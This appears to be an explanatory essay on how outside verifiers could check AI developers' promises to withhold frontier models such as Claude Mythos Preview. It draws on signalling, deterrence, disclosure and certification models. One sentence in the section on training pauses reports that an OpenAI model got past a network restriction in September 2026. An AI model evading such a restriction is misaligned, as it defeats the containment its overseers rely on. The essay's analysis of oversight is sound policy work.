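# Third-party verification of AI developers' commitments to withhold or release frontier models

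## What developers promise about releasing models, and what outsiders cannot see

In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report of its test results, gives its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws as the main reason. To believe that reason, an outsider would need to know what the model can do, why the company's managers decided as they did, who is using the model in the meantime, and what might change the managers' minds. Anthropic holds most of the evidence on all four points.

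Mythos Preview was a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the few companies that build such models. They usually sell access over the internet and keep the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, on servers they control. Since 2023, several of these companies have publicly promised to hold a model back, or to stop training it, if it becomes too dangerous. Restricting access is also becoming more common. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre, lists GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos as models whose developers limit access because of biological or cyber risks. A third-party verifier, a body outside the developer that checks its claims and reports to others, might make such promises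 easier to believe, but how much it could add depends on exactly what the developer has promised.

### Kinds of promise

A withholding commitment is a public promise not to release a model, or not to develop it further, until a stated condition is met. Most often, the condition is that safeguards are in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, reports that OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A promise to pause training goes further because it stops the developer from building the capability at all. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold works partly in this way because it calls for safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

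Other promises concern who gets the model and in what order. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and watches for harm before each new step. The steps begin inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, use by its own staff and release to customers as separate stages, each with its own protections. A developer can also stop at selected partners, and it may sell them a model that it withholds from the public. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven outside launch partners and over 40 further organisations received Mythos Preview for defensive security work, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out.

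In a release commitment, the developer promises to make a model or its weights available by a set date or under stated conditions. Some withholding commitments lapse once a competitor has released, or is about to release, something comparable.

The exact wording of a commitment matters. WaveSpeedAI's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthropic as having no plan to make that model generally available, but an "eventual goal" of letting users deploy models of its class at scale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released such a model, with added safeguards, less than three months later. The release broke no promise, but a reader who took the April announcement to cover a level of capability rather than one named model might have thought it did.

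### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Developers write most of their standing promises into a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and release decisions. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such frameworks. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

These promises follow the logic of an if-then commitment. As a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer describes it, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not ready. The developer first names a tripwire capability, which in the primer's main example is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. It then tests for that ability, mostly with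 tasks easier than the real one, since a model that fails easy tasks is unlikely to manage the hard one. If the model reaches the tripwire, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may keep it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. Because the tests are approximate, the developer can also act when the model seems close to the tripwire.

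Such a rule can depend heavily on judgement, as a clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, shows. The clause concerns a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or whose contribution to research plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under a companion clause, if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

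Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, how close its rivals are and whether the lead is gone. The company concedes that it will often lack the information it needs and have to use its best judgement. Outsiders who read the clause cannot tell whether it applies today.

California's Senate Bill 53 adds some legal weight by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though developers still choose most of its contents. Frameworks also do not cover every decision to withhold a model. Anthropic said its decision about Mythos Preview did not stem from the requirements of its scaling policy, so outsiders had no pre-written condition to check it against.

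### Four claims in one promise

A company that announces it is holding back a dangerous model makes four claims: that the model has the stated capability; that the company is withholding it because of the danger, not because of scarce computing power or for publicity; that the company is in fact withholding it, including from its own staff and from partners beyond those it has named; and that the company will keep the promise when it becomes hard to keep. Each claim needs different evidence, so a listener can reasonably believe some and doubt others.

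Claims about a model's capability are the easiest to check, provided the developer lets a tester in. The tester only has to show that an ability exists, whereas someone evaluating safety usually has to argue that one is absent. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview and found that it succeeded in expert-level hacking tasks 73 per cent of the time. The article added that independent evaluations suggest a real danger, but a "more bounded" one than the company had implied. A model may succeed because it has memorised similar problems, a technical difficulty that good test design can reduce.

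To check a developer's stated reason for withholding a model, an outsider would need records of the decision, such as minutes, internal messages, forecasts of computing capacity and draft price lists, all of which the developer holds. A company short of chips might have to ration an expensive model anyway, and citing safety would make the shortage look better. An outsider would want the computing figures to test that explanation, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information among the things the company cannot share publicly.

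The critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, supports the publicity explanation by pointing to the rise in Anthropic's valuation after the announcement and to the general release two months later. This is evidence about timing, and an honest company could have profited in the same way. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* finds the company's conduct understandable and attributes the cynicism to how Anthropic justifies it. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the delay of Mythos among the company's costly decisions but grants that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them. Motives are probably mixed in most such cases. A verifier with access to the records might do better to ask whether the danger alone would have been enough reason to withhold the model if the company had had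 plenty of chips and no publicity to gain, though even good records may not settle that.

Access logs, account lists, partner contracts and records of what runs on which servers would be evidence of whether a developer is actually withholding a model. The developer has most of these records. Cloud companies have some, since Glasswing partners could reach Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly.

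Internal use is hard for outsiders to verify. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company disclosed this and had not promised otherwise, but a model can do harm without any outside customers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers may deploy certain dangerous systems only internally, in which case tests of public products reveal little about them. Anthropic's scaling policy commits it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, but Anthropic again makes that determination itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August identifies one system only as "Model 2". Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints thezvi reprints, objects that a second, weaker Anthropic framework has no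 binding provisions on internal deployment.

**Durability.** Outsiders have only indirect evidence of whether a promise will last: its text, the rules for amending it, the legal penalties and the company's past behaviour. Much of this is public, but the company's forecasts of what restraint will cost are not. The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was redrafting its framework just after Astra, then an unreleased model, had neared a critical threshold, and that new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A redraft can tighten rules as well as loosen them, but a promise gives limited assurance if the company can rewrite it as a model approaches the threshold. However, OpenAI did apply the threshold on 1 September, when it rated Astra Critical in *Path to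 Astra* and accepted that this required stronger safeguards.

### Why release checks itself

If a developer promises to publish a model's weights by 1 March, anyone can check on 2 March whether they are available to download. If they are, users can test whether the model is as good as advertised. One release also fulfils the promise permanently, because the developer cannot recall weights that others have copied.

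A promise not to deploy a model applies every day, so no single event can show that the developer has kept it. To confirm it, someone would have to show that no employee or partner made unapproved use of the model on any server over the whole period. A leak can expose a breach, but the absence of leaks is weak evidence that the developer complied. The public would notice a general release at once, but not heavier internal use, a quiet addition to the list of partners, or the same model under another name.

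Pauses in training are just as hard to see from outside. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models after one of them got past a network restriction. The pause lasted 11 days according to OpenAI's own account, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Cautious developers are at a disadvantage because they can easily convince outsiders that they will release a model but have difficulty convincing them that they will withhold one, even when they are equally honest about both.

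### Two problems that need different remedies

Outsiders have two reasons to doubt a developer's promise to withhold a model. The first is an information problem, because only the developer knows whether it is sincere. The second is a commitment problem, because even a sincere developer may later change its mind. Access to internal records helps with the information problem, as do costly signals, which are actions an insincere company would lose too much by imitating, but neither prevents a board from later changing the policy.

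Anthropic's policy is the clearest case of the commitment problem so far. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also read the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

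The person who led the rewrite defended it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that the text had always said it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. The post concedes that readers easily got the impression the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the post objected that if the promise had been conditional all along, the policy could have said so directly, and called the move from unconditional to conditional "massive".

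The commenter has the stronger argument, at least about what outsiders were entitled to expect. But the episode could have happened without anyone at Anthropic being insincere in 2023. An auditor with complete access in 2024 could have truthfully reported that the managers meant what they had written, and readers of that report would still have been wrong about what would happen in 2026. The amendment Anthropic (2026) made in April does not help much. It clarifies that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company has that freedom, and the amendment does not oblige Anthropic to use it.

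### Who could do the checking

Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or company, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim or commitment is true. For example, testing a model's hacking skill is evaluation, while confirming that a developer has given access only to those on a named list is verification. Promises to withhold a model need a good deal of verification.

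Government institutes, non-profit evaluators and commercial auditors are all candidates to verify developers' commitments. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Non-profit evaluators include METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk. Anthropic has engaged a commercial auditor, the consultancy Accenture. The independence of both non-profit and commercial auditors depends partly on who pays them, and Brundage and colleagues want new payment models that make them less dependent on the companies they inspect. Anthropic says it considers evaluators independent if they hold no equity in the developer and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

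Outside evaluators work under widely different terms, even at the same company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes, while six METR researchers now work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access close to that of its own staff. The METR researchers still do not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

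Reviewers with this kind of access can disagree with the developer. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had a contractual right to redact non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose whether the company had used it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" from a companion METR report and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. Readers of such a report still have to rely on trust, though trusting METR is probably better than trusting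 Anthropic.

METR depends on what Anthropic chooses to show it. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

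## When a promise is believable and what a verifier adds

When a developer announces that it is withholding a dangerous model and no outsider can see its records, people can still ask which kinds of developer would make that announcement. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in job applicants and governments, and their models give fairly exact conditions for believing a promise. The models also help separate the part of the problem that a third-party verifier can solve from the part it cannot.

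### What words alone can convey

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and outsiders cannot check it. Cheap talk can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour, the sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.

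A textbook version of the model shows how coarse the developer's message must be. Suppose an AI model's true safety score is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Regulators want to give the developer exactly as much freedom as the score warrants, and the developer wants 5 points more. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the freedom granted and the freedom it wants. The developer can then credibly send at most three messages: that the score is below about 13, between 13 and 47, or above 47. Regulators respond with the midpoint of each interval, roughly 7, 30 or 73. A developer at the lower boundary would like a response of about 18, which is halfway between 7 and 30, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. On any finer scale, developers would exaggerate, so their reports wouldn't be credible. If the developer wanted 25 points more than its score warranted,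 no message would convey anything.

Developers may make vague safety statements in good faith, since a vague claim may be the most that a biased speaker can credibly make. A bare promise to withhold a model is even less informative. Sincere and insincere developers both make it, because being believed brings goodwill and may ward off regulation, so a sensible listener learns nothing from it.

### When a costly act separates the sincere from the insincere

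Michael Spence proposed the usual remedy in 1973, in a model of the job market where workers know their own ability and employers do not. Quek (2020) notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that education in the model does not make workers more productive. Able workers find it easier to acquire, so employers can infer ability from it.

The same reasoning gives a condition for developers. Let V be what outsiders' belief is worth to a developer, and C the cost of some act that might win it. A sincere developer performs the act if its own cost is no more than V. An insincere developer refrains if its cost is greater than V. The act therefore separates the two when

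C(sincere) ≤ V < C(insincere).

Suppose, for illustration, that being believed is worth 100 to a developer. A long public essay about safety costs either a sincere or an insincere developer 5, so both publish one. Opening the access logs to an inspector might cost the sincere developer 60 in staff time and the insincere one 150, because the insincere one would also have to end or relocate the use it is hiding. Only the sincere developer would agree, so agreeing is itself evidence of sincerity, even before the inspector reads the logs.

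An act makes a promise more believable only if it costs the two developers different amounts. An act that costs both of them 90 is expensive, but it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

This derivation assumes that being believed is worth the same to both developers, which may be too generous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It finds that an aggressive state gains more from a reputation for restraint than a restrained state does, because it keeps the chance to exploit its advantage later. The aggressive state would therefore make any sacrifice that the restrained state would make. A company has much less to gain from deceit than a superpower, but an insincere developer can also gain more from being believed than a sincere one, because it gets both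 the goodwill and the proceeds of breaking its promise. But a sincere developer may value being believed very highly if it hopes its rivals will also slow down. Expensive gestures of caution are weak evidence unless there is some reason to think that an insincere company would find them more expensive or less rewarding than a sincere one would.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A sender can also change its own future incentives. Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands.

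Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, offered one explanation of what makes a promise binding. He modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a penalty from his own public that grows as the public confrontation goes on. In the model, once the crisis has begun, publicly known differences in military strength have no direct effect on who backs down. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to do so, and Fearon therefore suggested that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states. Researchers disagree about whether publics punish leaders in this way, and a company has no voters. Still, the model shows that an audience cost requires an audience that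 has heard the promise and will notice if it is broken.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares two ways a leader can send a costly signal. He can tie his hands by creating audience costs that he will suffer only if he fails to follow through, or he can sink costs by incurring them immediately, for example by mobilising troops. In equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. If bluffers were willing to send a signal, receivers would discount it, so only signals that bluffers would not send are persuasive.

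Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this makes war more likely. A leader loses nothing by giving his word if he keeps it, but he may be unable to retreat from a crisis he would rather leave. Similarly, a company that has firmly bound itself to withhold a model may have to keep doing so after circumstances have made the promise unwise. Anthropic described its old scaling policy in roughly these terms when it replaced it.

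Fearon noted that leaders sometimes bluff, contrary to the model. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offered one explanation. Mobilising troops sinks costs, because the state pays whatever happens, and it also ties hands, because it improves the chance of winning a war. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible in equilibrium. Many acts by AI developers similarly combine the two effects. Delaying a release loses the company revenue at once and raises public expectations that it would disappoint if it later backed down. Outsiders should hesitate to treat even a visibly expensive act of this kind as proof of sincerity.

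### Four kinds of cost

Quek observed that Fearon's two signals differ in whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these distinctions gives four types of signal. An instalment cost falls in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. A reducible cost is immediate, but the sender can offset it later by following through. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which are costly in peacetime but reduce the cost of fighting a war.

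*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, applies the four types to AI and includes a case study of how companies released large language models. The table pairs some of its examples with the results of Quek's experiments. Quek gave 1,707 American adults a story in which one country threatens another with war over territory, varied the type of cost and its size on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked how likely the country was to carry out its threat. Answers ran from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

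| Signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI, from CSET | Average credibility at costs of 0, 2 and 10, from Quek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing use of tools that account for AI chips in data centres | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
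| Reducible cost | At once, with an offset if it follows through | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret more easily | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Of the four types of cost, only reducible costs raised credibility when they were low. High costs clearly raised it for every type except instalments, where the difference from a costless signal was not statistically significant.

Comparisons between the rows are much less reliable. At a cost of zero, all four signals amount to the same bare threat, yet the averages range from 3.11 to 4.45. Quek assigned people to the four experiments at random, so the wording of the story probably explains this gap. The gap is larger than the full effect of a high cost for three of the four types of signal. The experiments also concern threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently. Some evidence suggests that experienced politicians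 respond as the public does. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that tied hands and sunk costs both affected how members of Israel's parliament judged resolve.

CSET's brief also lists licensing and registration requirements under sunk costs, but these fit developers' promises less well than some of its other examples. A requirement may show that the government imposing it is serious. It reveals little about a company, because sincere and insincere companies both have to comply. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that commercial actors may think about the costs of signals differently from governments.

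Instalment costs matter more here because CSET puts sustained verification in that category. A developer that agrees to host outside inspectors for three years takes on a cost that continues whether or not it behaves well. Quek points out that if the sender can stop paying, the signal itself has a commitment problem and may need a tied-hands device to support it. By that reasoning, an inspection agreement that the developer can cancel at will is a weaker signal than one with a fixed term or a penalty for leaving.

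Patell and Guest assessed whether each of the four types could make promises of restraint credible. Sunk costs and instalments do poorly, since neither changes what an aggressive state wants to do once it has the advantage. Tied hands could work only if the penalty exceeds the gain from exploitation, and Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary audience costs are large enough. They think reducible costs are among the more promising options and give the example of escrow, in which a state would deposit assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. They concede that such arrangements are unfamiliar and that the deposit might still be too small. A developer could similarly deposit money with a trustee and recover it at the end of the withholding period if it had kept its commitment. The trustee would need someone to tell it whether the developer had complied.

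### Raising the chance that a breach comes to light

This brings in the verifier. Let G be what a developer gains by secretly breaking its promise, p the chance that outsiders detect the breach, and L what the developer loses if they do, including any part of the gain that it has to give back. A developer that breaks its promise can expect to gain G and lose p × L. It therefore keeps the promise if

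p × L ≥ G.

Suppose, for illustration, that secretly using a withheld model is worth 400 to the developer and that exposure would mean a loss of 1,000. If outsiders depend on leaks, the probability of exposure, p, might be 0.1. The expected loss is then only 100, so the developer gains by breaking the promise. If a verifier raises p to 0.5, the expected loss rises to 500. The developer then does better to comply, as it does whenever p is above 0.4.

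Now suppose that the loss from exposure, L, is only 300. Even certain detection would not deter the developer, because 300 is less than 400. A verifier raises the probability of detection, p, but the loss has to come from customers, investors, courts, regulators or a forfeited deposit. Whether these impose serious losses on AI companies is a separate question.

The two quantities can partly substitute for each other. With L at 300 and p at 0.5, a deposit of 500 would raise the expected loss to 400. With p at 0.1, the deposit would have to be 3,700 to reach the same expected loss. An escrow arrangement therefore becomes close to impossible to afford when detection is weak.

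False alarms weaken the deterrent. If the verifier wrongly accuses compliant developers with probability f, a developer that keeps its word also risks the loss, so the condition becomes (p − f) × L ≥ G. With p at 0.5 and f at 0.05, the expected penalty added by cheating falls from 500 to 450, which is still enough to deter it.

The longer a breach lasts, the more likely a verifier is to find it. If an inspector has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a continuing breach each month, the chance of detection passes 40 per cent in the fifth month. A verifier who stays on site may therefore deter a breach that a single visit would not, although a longer breach may also be worth more to the developer. The gain from breaking the promise can also rise suddenly. If a rival is about to launch and the gain rises from 400 to 600, an expected loss of 500 is no longer enough to deter a breach.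 Patell and Guest call the equivalent difficulty for states the power shift problem, because penalties that look large today may look trivial to a state that has become far more powerful. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people who made the promise may leave or change their minds. Here the inequality has an advantage over evidence of sincerity, because if p and L are high enough, the promise should hold even under managers who never believed in it.

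Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of breaking the promise. A developer might, for example, destroy the weights of a dangerous model. No penalty would then be needed, but verification would be more demanding because outsiders would have to be confident that no copy survived.

### Models of release races

Competition is one reason for G to be large, and a few economists have modelled it. Qi (2026) notes that earlier race models mostly concern the choice between safe and unsafe development. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* instead models two developers choosing when to release. Quality improves with time, the harm from a release falls as quality rises, and the first to release takes the larger share of the market. If both plan to release on the same date, each can gain by releasing slightly earlier, which pulls the release date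 forward. In Qi's numerical example, the two competitors release at time 0.38, whereas a monopolist would release at 2.40 and a planner who counted harm to society would release at 2.64.

Qi then lets the developers announce minimum release dates. If the announcements are cheap talk, the developers ignore them and still release at 0.38. Qi defines an announcement as credible if others can observe a breach and punish it. With credible announcements, the developers can wait until 2.40, and society does almost as well as under an ideal legal standard.

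That second result is weaker than it looks, because once a commitment counts as credible, the model rules out early release without including a probability of detection (p) or a size of penalty (L). Qi's figures give a rough idea of how large the penalty would have to be. If both developers have promised to wait until 2.40 and one releases just before, its market share rises from 50 to 70 per cent, which increases its profit by 40 per cent. The expected penalty, p × L, would have to be worth at least as much as that gain.

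There are other reasons to be cautious about the paper. It has one author, has not been peer reviewed, and is labelled "Preliminary and incomplete". It assumes that better models are safer, but developers withhold models such as Mythos Preview because greater capability makes them more dangerous. It also covers only public releases, not secret internal use. Its central equilibrium looks wrong on the payoffs given. If both developers release at 0.38, each earns about 0.15, but either could earn about 0.21 by letting the other go first and waiting until 2.40. One early release followed by a later one would fit the payoffs better. The paper is best read as an illustration of why unchecked promises may not slow a race, which the simple inequality already supports.

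### How far a clean report should change a listener's mind

Second, a verifier changes what outsiders believe. As an illustration, suppose 100 developers have all made the same promise. Forty are sincere and keep it, and 60 are breaking it, so before any inspection an outsider should give each developer a 40 per cent chance of being sincere. Suppose also that a verifier catches 60 per cent of the breaches and wrongly reports a breach by 5 per cent of the sincere developers.

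The verifier gives clean reports to 38 of the 40 sincere developers and 24 of the 60 insincere ones, so about 61 per cent of the 62 developers with clean reports are sincere. A clean report from a fairly good verifier therefore moves the listener only from moderate doubt to moderate trust. A bad report is far more informative. Two sincere developers and 36 insincere ones receive one, so a developer with a bad report has about a 5 per cent chance of being sincere.

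Suppose that developers can turn half of the bad reports into clean ones, perhaps by using a redaction right like the one Anthropic held over METR's review. One more sincere developer and 18 more insincere ones now have clean reports, so 39 of the 81 developers with clean reports are sincere, or about 48 per cent. A clean report now gives almost no reassurance, even though the inspectors are as skilled as before. A listener who does not know about the editing will still put the figure at 61 per cent, which is too high.

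Editing also weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, a verifier that catches 60 per cent of breaches imposes an expected loss of 600, which exceeds the gain of 400. If editing keeps half of its findings from the public, the expected loss falls to 300, and the developer again gains by breaking its promise.

A rule that lets the verifier disclose whether the developer changed the report can fix much of this. In the example, the 62 unaltered clean reports would again justify 61 per cent confidence, while readers would distrust the 19 altered ones. Real redactions are harder to interpret because a company may have good reasons to remove a trade secret.

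The example assumes that every insincere developer is already breaking its promise. A clean report therefore gives little information about how long a promise will last, which depends on whether p × L stays greater than G.

### Why silence should be damning, and often is not

Developers can also choose whether to invite a verifier. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two groups. In one, which includes Crawford and Sobel's model, senders may say anything. In the other, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in separate 1981 papers, senders can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A verifier moves a developer from the first situation towards the second, because the developer can still refuse an inspection but can no longer invent its result.

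Under Grossman and Milgrom's assumptions, listeners can infer bad news from silence. Suppose again that safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that every developer can prove its score at no cost. If listeners assume that silent developers average 50, those with scores above 50 will publish. The remaining silent developers average 25, so those above 25 publish as well, and the process continues until only the worst have reason to stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. It implies that if outsiders always assumed the worst about silent developers, they would not have to force anyone to disclose.

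In practice, many developers disclose only part of what they know, and their audiences do not conclude that the rest is terrible. Ronald Dye gave one explanation in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which is that the audience may not know whether a company has anything to disclose. A company with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news, because a company without results cannot easily prove that it has none.

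If half of all developers have never run the relevant test, and everyone knows this, then developers with safety scores below about 41 stay silent, and listeners rate silent developers at about 41. If only a tenth have not run the test, the threshold falls to about 24. A verifier can therefore help without publishing any results, by confirming that the test took place and that the developer has the findings. Listeners can then no longer attribute the developer's silence to a lack of results.

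Developers can also have honest reasons for secrecy. Publishing details of computing capacity or training methods may help rivals, and describing a dangerous capability may help criminals. Because of these risks, some developers with good results will also stay silent, which makes silence weaker evidence of bad results. A confidential inspection reduces the problem because the verifier can see the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. A developer has fewer honest reasons to refuse a confidential inspection by a body it has no good reason to distrust.

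### When the developer pays the certifier

This solution depends on how much the verifier reveals. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) studies a certifier that tests sellers for a fee, never lies, and chooses in advance what to publish about those it tests. A certifier with no competitors may choose to publish almost nothing.

The reason is that sellers fear looking like the worst. Suppose again that scores range from 0 to 100, and that the certifier announces only whether a seller has submitted to its test. If buyers assume that uncertified sellers score 0, every seller wants the certificate, including the weakest. Because every seller has it, buyers value a certified seller at the average of 50, and the certifier can charge nearly 50 even though the certificate doesn't distinguish one seller from another. Publishing exact scores would earn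 the certifier less, because weak sellers would no longer pay that much.

In this model, information is lost only through the certifier's choice of what to publish. Its tests may be excellent, and nobody takes a bribe or falsifies a result. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Competition for clients might also make AI auditors more lenient, but his model excludes this by assuming that certifiers always tell the truth. A verifier that relies on public or charitable money has less reason to sell uninformative certificates, but it may still need the developer's consent to enter the building. Readers of a certificate should find out which developers the verifier has refused to certify and what it would have published if the result had been bad.

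## Why a critic's agreement or dissent carries information

A certificate may reveal little if the developer picks and pays the certifier. Outsiders can also listen to people the developer did not pick, such as rivals, campaigners and unhappy staff, some of whom would be glad to catch it breaking a commitment. Political scientists have studied a similar situation in democracies, where an opposition party comments publicly on the government's threats to other countries. Their models imply that domestic opponents can make a government more believable abroad.

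### How an opposition makes threats believable

The main model is Kenneth Schultz's, from *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998). In a crisis, a government knows whether it would go to war, but the foreign state it is threatening does not. The foreign state has reason to doubt any threat because war would hurt the government too, and a government that would never fight has reason to bluff. Schultz added a second informed speaker, an opposition party that competes with the government for votes.

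The government moves first, by making a threat or leaving things as they are. If it makes a threat, the opposition publicly supports or opposes it. The foreign state watches both parties, then concedes or resists. If it resists, the government has to fight or back down, and voters later judge both parties by the result.

The opposition knows much of what the government knows. *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (Schultz, 2001) attributes this to turnover in office and to the opposition's seats in the legislature. When the government threatens war, the opposition uses this knowledge to win votes. If it expects a popular war with few losses, it supports the threat to avoid having opposed a success and to deny the government a campaign issue. If it expects a failure with heavy losses, it opposes the threat so that it can benefit from the voters' anger.

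The foreign state can therefore draw conclusions from how the opposition responds to a threat. If the opposition supports it, a party that knows the facts and would gain from a fiasco does not expect one. The opposition also has little reason to join in a bluff, because the government would take most of the credit if it worked, and the opposition would have given up its best line of attack if it failed. Schultz calls the resulting increase in credibility the confirmatory effect. He argues that a threat with the opposition's support is more believable than one from a dictatorship where nobody dissents, because the opposition was free to refuse.

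Dissent has the opposite effect. A government with weak support for war wants to hide that weakness, but its opponents gain by publicising it, and the foreign state then has good reason to resist.

The prospect of public dissent can deter a government from bluffing. Suppose a government with no intention of fighting gains 100 if the foreign state gives way and loses 50 if it has to back down. Without dissent, the foreign state might give way 60 per cent of the time, so the bluff is worth 60 − 20 = 40 on average. If dissent cuts the chance of success to 20 per cent, the bluff is worth 20 − 40 = −20, and the government does better not to bluff. In this example, even a two-in-three chance of dissent is enough to reduce the bluff's average value to zero.

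This restraining effect is hard to observe because governments avoid threats that they expect the opposition to attack. Schultz (2001), in *Credibility undermined*, notes that such threats may be quite rare and therefore studies them through detailed cases. Similarly, if an AI company decides against a misleading announcement because its own researchers would contradict it, outsiders see neither the announcement nor the dissent.

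Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, compares two accounts of how democracy affects international disputes. In the older account, democratic leaders are cautious because voters can remove them after a bad war, so foreign states should doubt their threats and resist them more often. In the other, democracy reveals which threats are real, so foreign states should resist less often. His data on disputes from 1816 to 1980 fit the second account. Critics of a developer could similarly have two separate effects, by making a broken promise more damaging to the developer and by helping outsiders tell which promises are real.

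### Doubts about the model

The model depends on the opposition dissenting only when it expects failure. Levy and Mabe argue in *Politically Motivated Opposition to War* that an opposition may instead resist a war because it expects a victory that would strengthen its opponents at home. In July 1914, the Hungarian prime minister, Tisza, initially opposed war with Serbia. He feared that a victorious Austria-Hungary would annex Slavic territory and that the Hungarians would lose influence within the empire, so an observer would have been wrong to read his opposition as a forecast of defeat. He agreed to support the war once the Austrians declared that they would not seek annexations.

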